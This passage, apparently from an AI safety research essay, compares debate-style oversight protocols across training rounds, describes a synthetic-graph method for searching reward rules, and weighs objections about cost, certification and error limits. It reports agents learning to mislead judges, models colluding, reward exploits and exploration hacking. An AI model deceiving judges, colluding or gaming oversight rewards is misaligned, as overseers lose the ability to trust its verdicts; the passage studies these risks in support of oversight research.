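| Cost per correct verdict in round 10, leaving out harm | $20 | $50 | $60 |
| Rounds needed to repair the planted fault | No repair | 2 | 1 |

Someone who tested only the first round would choose X. By round ten, X has the most errors in the ordinary test and slightly rewards lying, because its participants have learned to mislead the judge.

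Z comes first on five of the nine measures, but its error rate almost quadruples when participants can exchange messages. If a designer can't tolerate more than 10% wrong verdicts under any of the conditions in the table, only Y qualifies. Z would become the better choice if the designer could reliably block communication and didn't need to rely on the verdicts in the early rounds.

X could still be the better choice for some work because it costs less. In round ten, a verdict costs $17 under X and $46.50 under Y, and Y makes 8 fewer errors per 100 verdicts. Y therefore costs about $370 more for each error it avoids. Someone who loses less than that from a wrong verdict, and who isn't using the verdicts for training, would do better with X.

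Adding the rows into a single score would hide these choices in the weights. It would also let designers game the score by improving whichever row was easiest to improve. It is safer to set minimum standards first and then compare the protocols that meet them.

### Synthetic scalable oversight

The nearest existing method is synthetic scalable oversight, described in 2026. It replaces a real research problem with a random graph, and language models with tiny agents. Training these agents takes so little compute that researchers can try thousands of reward rules and let the agents adapt to each one.

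The researchers see testing on synthetic graphs as a middle way between two established approaches. Experiments on questions with known answers use real language, but only on problems small enough for today's models and experts. Mathematical theorems about debate cover problems of any size, but it is hard to tell whether a real problem satisfies their assumptions. Researchers can make a synthetic graph as large as they like and adjust its statistical properties to match real data.

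The worked example is mathematics. Each theorem has two nodes in the graph, one for the claim that it is true and one for the claim that it is false. A link between two nodes represents how much a proof of one would help an agent to prove the other. Some theorems are targets that the agents are supposed to prove or disprove. The program sets in advance which claims are true and hides this from the agents.

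The program generates a graph with a Barabási–Albert model, in which new nodes tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections. A few theorems therefore become central and most stay peripheral, much as a few papers get most citations. The program then samples the truth values and link strengths jointly, so that a claim with a strong link from a true claim is more likely to be true.

Each agent sees only a limited number of theorems at a time and has a private library and access to a public one. It can try to prove a claim from other claims with known proofs, suggest new theorems, or estimate whether a claim is true and what would help to prove it. It can also publish theorems and proofs or send signals to the other agents. The graph determines whether each attempt succeeds.

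The agents had fewer than 10,000 parameters in total, and the developers could complete dozens of training runs within minutes on eight GPUs. They represented the reward rule as a neural network with fewer than 500 parameters. For each agent and each public claim, the network keeps three numbers in memory. It receives two signals from the agent and six facts about the situation, such as whether the agent has just proved the claim. It then updates its memory and sets the agent's reward. Depending on its parameters, the network can act as a shared team reward, a system of bounties, a prediction market, or a reward rule nobody has thought of.

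The developers used SHADE, an evolutionary search program, to search about 4,000 of these reward rules. They trained new agents under each rule and scored it by how many targets the agents settled, with more credit for settling them earlier. The best rule beat three the developers had designed by hand: a team reward whenever any agent settled a target, a prediction market, and a bounty for proving any statement at all. They haven't yet worked out how to interpret the winning rule.

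This comes close to an institutional test, because it scores a rule by what agents discover after adapting to it, and agents can build on each other's published proofs. But the graph, not a judge, determines whether a proof succeeds, so agents can't pass off a false proof, though they can send unhelpful signals. A reward rule that works well there might work badly where participants can mislead a judge. The search also picked the best of thousands of candidates for this kind of graph, while the three hand-designed rules weren't tuned for it, which may account for part of the difference.

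The developers have proposed debate versions but haven't built them. In the simplest, each node of the graph is a claim, and the links represent how the judge thinks claims bear on one another. Two debaters take turns revealing claims, and the judge estimates the answer from the revealed part of the graph. The right answer is whatever the judge would conclude after seeing the whole graph. This definition would hide a mistake that the judge always makes, as it does in the debate theorems of Li and colleagues.

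A more elaborate version would also search for debate rules, with a limit on how many claims the judge can examine. Another version would add experiments that cost money, and agents would ask for a budget to run them. The designer would score the protocol by how well it predicted certain results, minus what the agents spent. This version would be a cheap way to rehearse the part of the ten-round experiment that varies the research budget.

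The results depend on how realistic the graphs are, and realistic graphs are hard to make. Mathlib, a large library of formal proofs, could serve as a model, but its editors leave out duplicate proofs and useless theorems, so a rule that pays a bounty for proving anything at all would look good in a graph based on it. Asking language models to list claims and connections produces a less selective graph but costs more. The developers warn that a debate protocol might look good when related arguments cluster together and bad when they don't.

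They also haven't paired their trained mathematics agents with language models that would do the proving, which they regard as the final test of whether the graphs are realistic. For debate, their next goal is a synthetic version that ranks protocols in the same order as experiments in ordinary language. But the order in those experiments often changes with the judge and the task, and a synthetic test would have to reproduce these reversals too. Until it does, it is better suited to screening out bad rules than to choosing the rules for a real system.

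### Objections that limit the test

The ten-round experiment would take a lot of compute, because running three protocols at two budgets, with five repetitions of ten rounds each, requires 300 rounds of training. Debate is also slow to train. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues needed more steps to reach peak accuracy with a critic than without one, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver. Giving the critic its own weights would have doubled the memory needed.

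Testers can save money by screening protocols with the agent score difference or synthetic graphs and running the full experiment only on the best two. Other savings would weaken the test. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used critics that did not train alongside the solver, the results were about the same as with no critic, or worse. Testing smaller models could miss collusion, because half of the models in *SCARCE* formed no coalitions. By the time a long trial ends, developers may have replaced the models that took part. The test is therefore practical mainly for protocols that a developer expects to use for years, over several generations of models.

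Another objection is that rewarding new methods will also reward new exploits. In the experiment, the designer can use the answer key to check whether a method that raises a participant's win rate also reduces wrong verdicts, and count it as a discovery only if it does. Outside the experiment there is no answer key, and the same reward encourages both discoveries and exploits. Buhl and colleagues similarly argue that exploration is much more useful when designers have good reason to trust the reward. A stronger incentive to improve is therefore worth having only if participants already gain more from finding the truth than from misleading the judge. Otherwise, the designer should weaken the incentive or improve the judge first.

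Using hidden questions with known answers also limits what the experiment can establish. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* sets out three conditions for training on an easily checked task to carry over to a harder one. Success on the first task must reliably indicate success on the second, this connection must still hold in real use after training, and the performance itself must carry over. The same conditions apply to testing a protocol. Short proofs with planted errors may meet them fairly well for long proofs. They are much less likely to do so for judging whether a research plan is promising, where experts disagree about the answers, and running more rounds would not change that.

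### Objections that call for a safety floor

A fixed protocol is easier to certify than one whose rules keep changing, because evidence about one set of rules may not apply to the next. For an AI system that does research inside an AI company, Buhl and colleagues propose that the developer would have to show that the system has learned to play the debate game well, that good play means mostly honest answers, that the error rate won't rise above a set limit during use, and that the company can tolerate that many errors. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong case for all this, partly because nobody knows how to rule out exploration hacking.

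In their plan, the rules of debate stay fixed but the models keep training throughout deployment. So even a certificate for a fixed protocol depends on evidence about how participants change over time, which the ten-round experiment would help supply. The certification objection applies more to repairs. A designer can address it by releasing rules in numbered versions and keeping the old version in force until the new one passes the same tests. This delays repairs, so the designer also needs the power to stop using the protocol at once if someone finds a serious fault.

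The other objection is that someone deciding whether to rely on a protocol today needs to know its current error rate, because later improvement doesn't help if the protocol approves a dangerous program in the first round. This is correct, so every protocol should have to stay below a maximum error rate before its long-run advantages count. If a protocol makes no errors on *n* independent questions, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a protocol meets a 1% limit therefore takes about 300 questions with no errors.

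The limit should depend on how much harm can accumulate before anyone responds. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if the harm from one bad decision, multiplied by the number of decisions between retraining runs, is small compared with everything at stake. If one bad decision can cost $1,000 and the developer retrains every 50 decisions, losses could reach $50,000 before a correction. In their example, the research system works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, sends back a paper, and is then reset.

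They would also hold several debates about the paper and use it only if it passes all of them. If the debates are independent, a false paper with a 10% chance of passing each one has a 0.1% chance of passing three. A sound paper with a 95% chance of passing each one would pass all three about 86% of the time. But if false papers pass because of a blind spot that every judge shares, the second and third debates add almost no protection.
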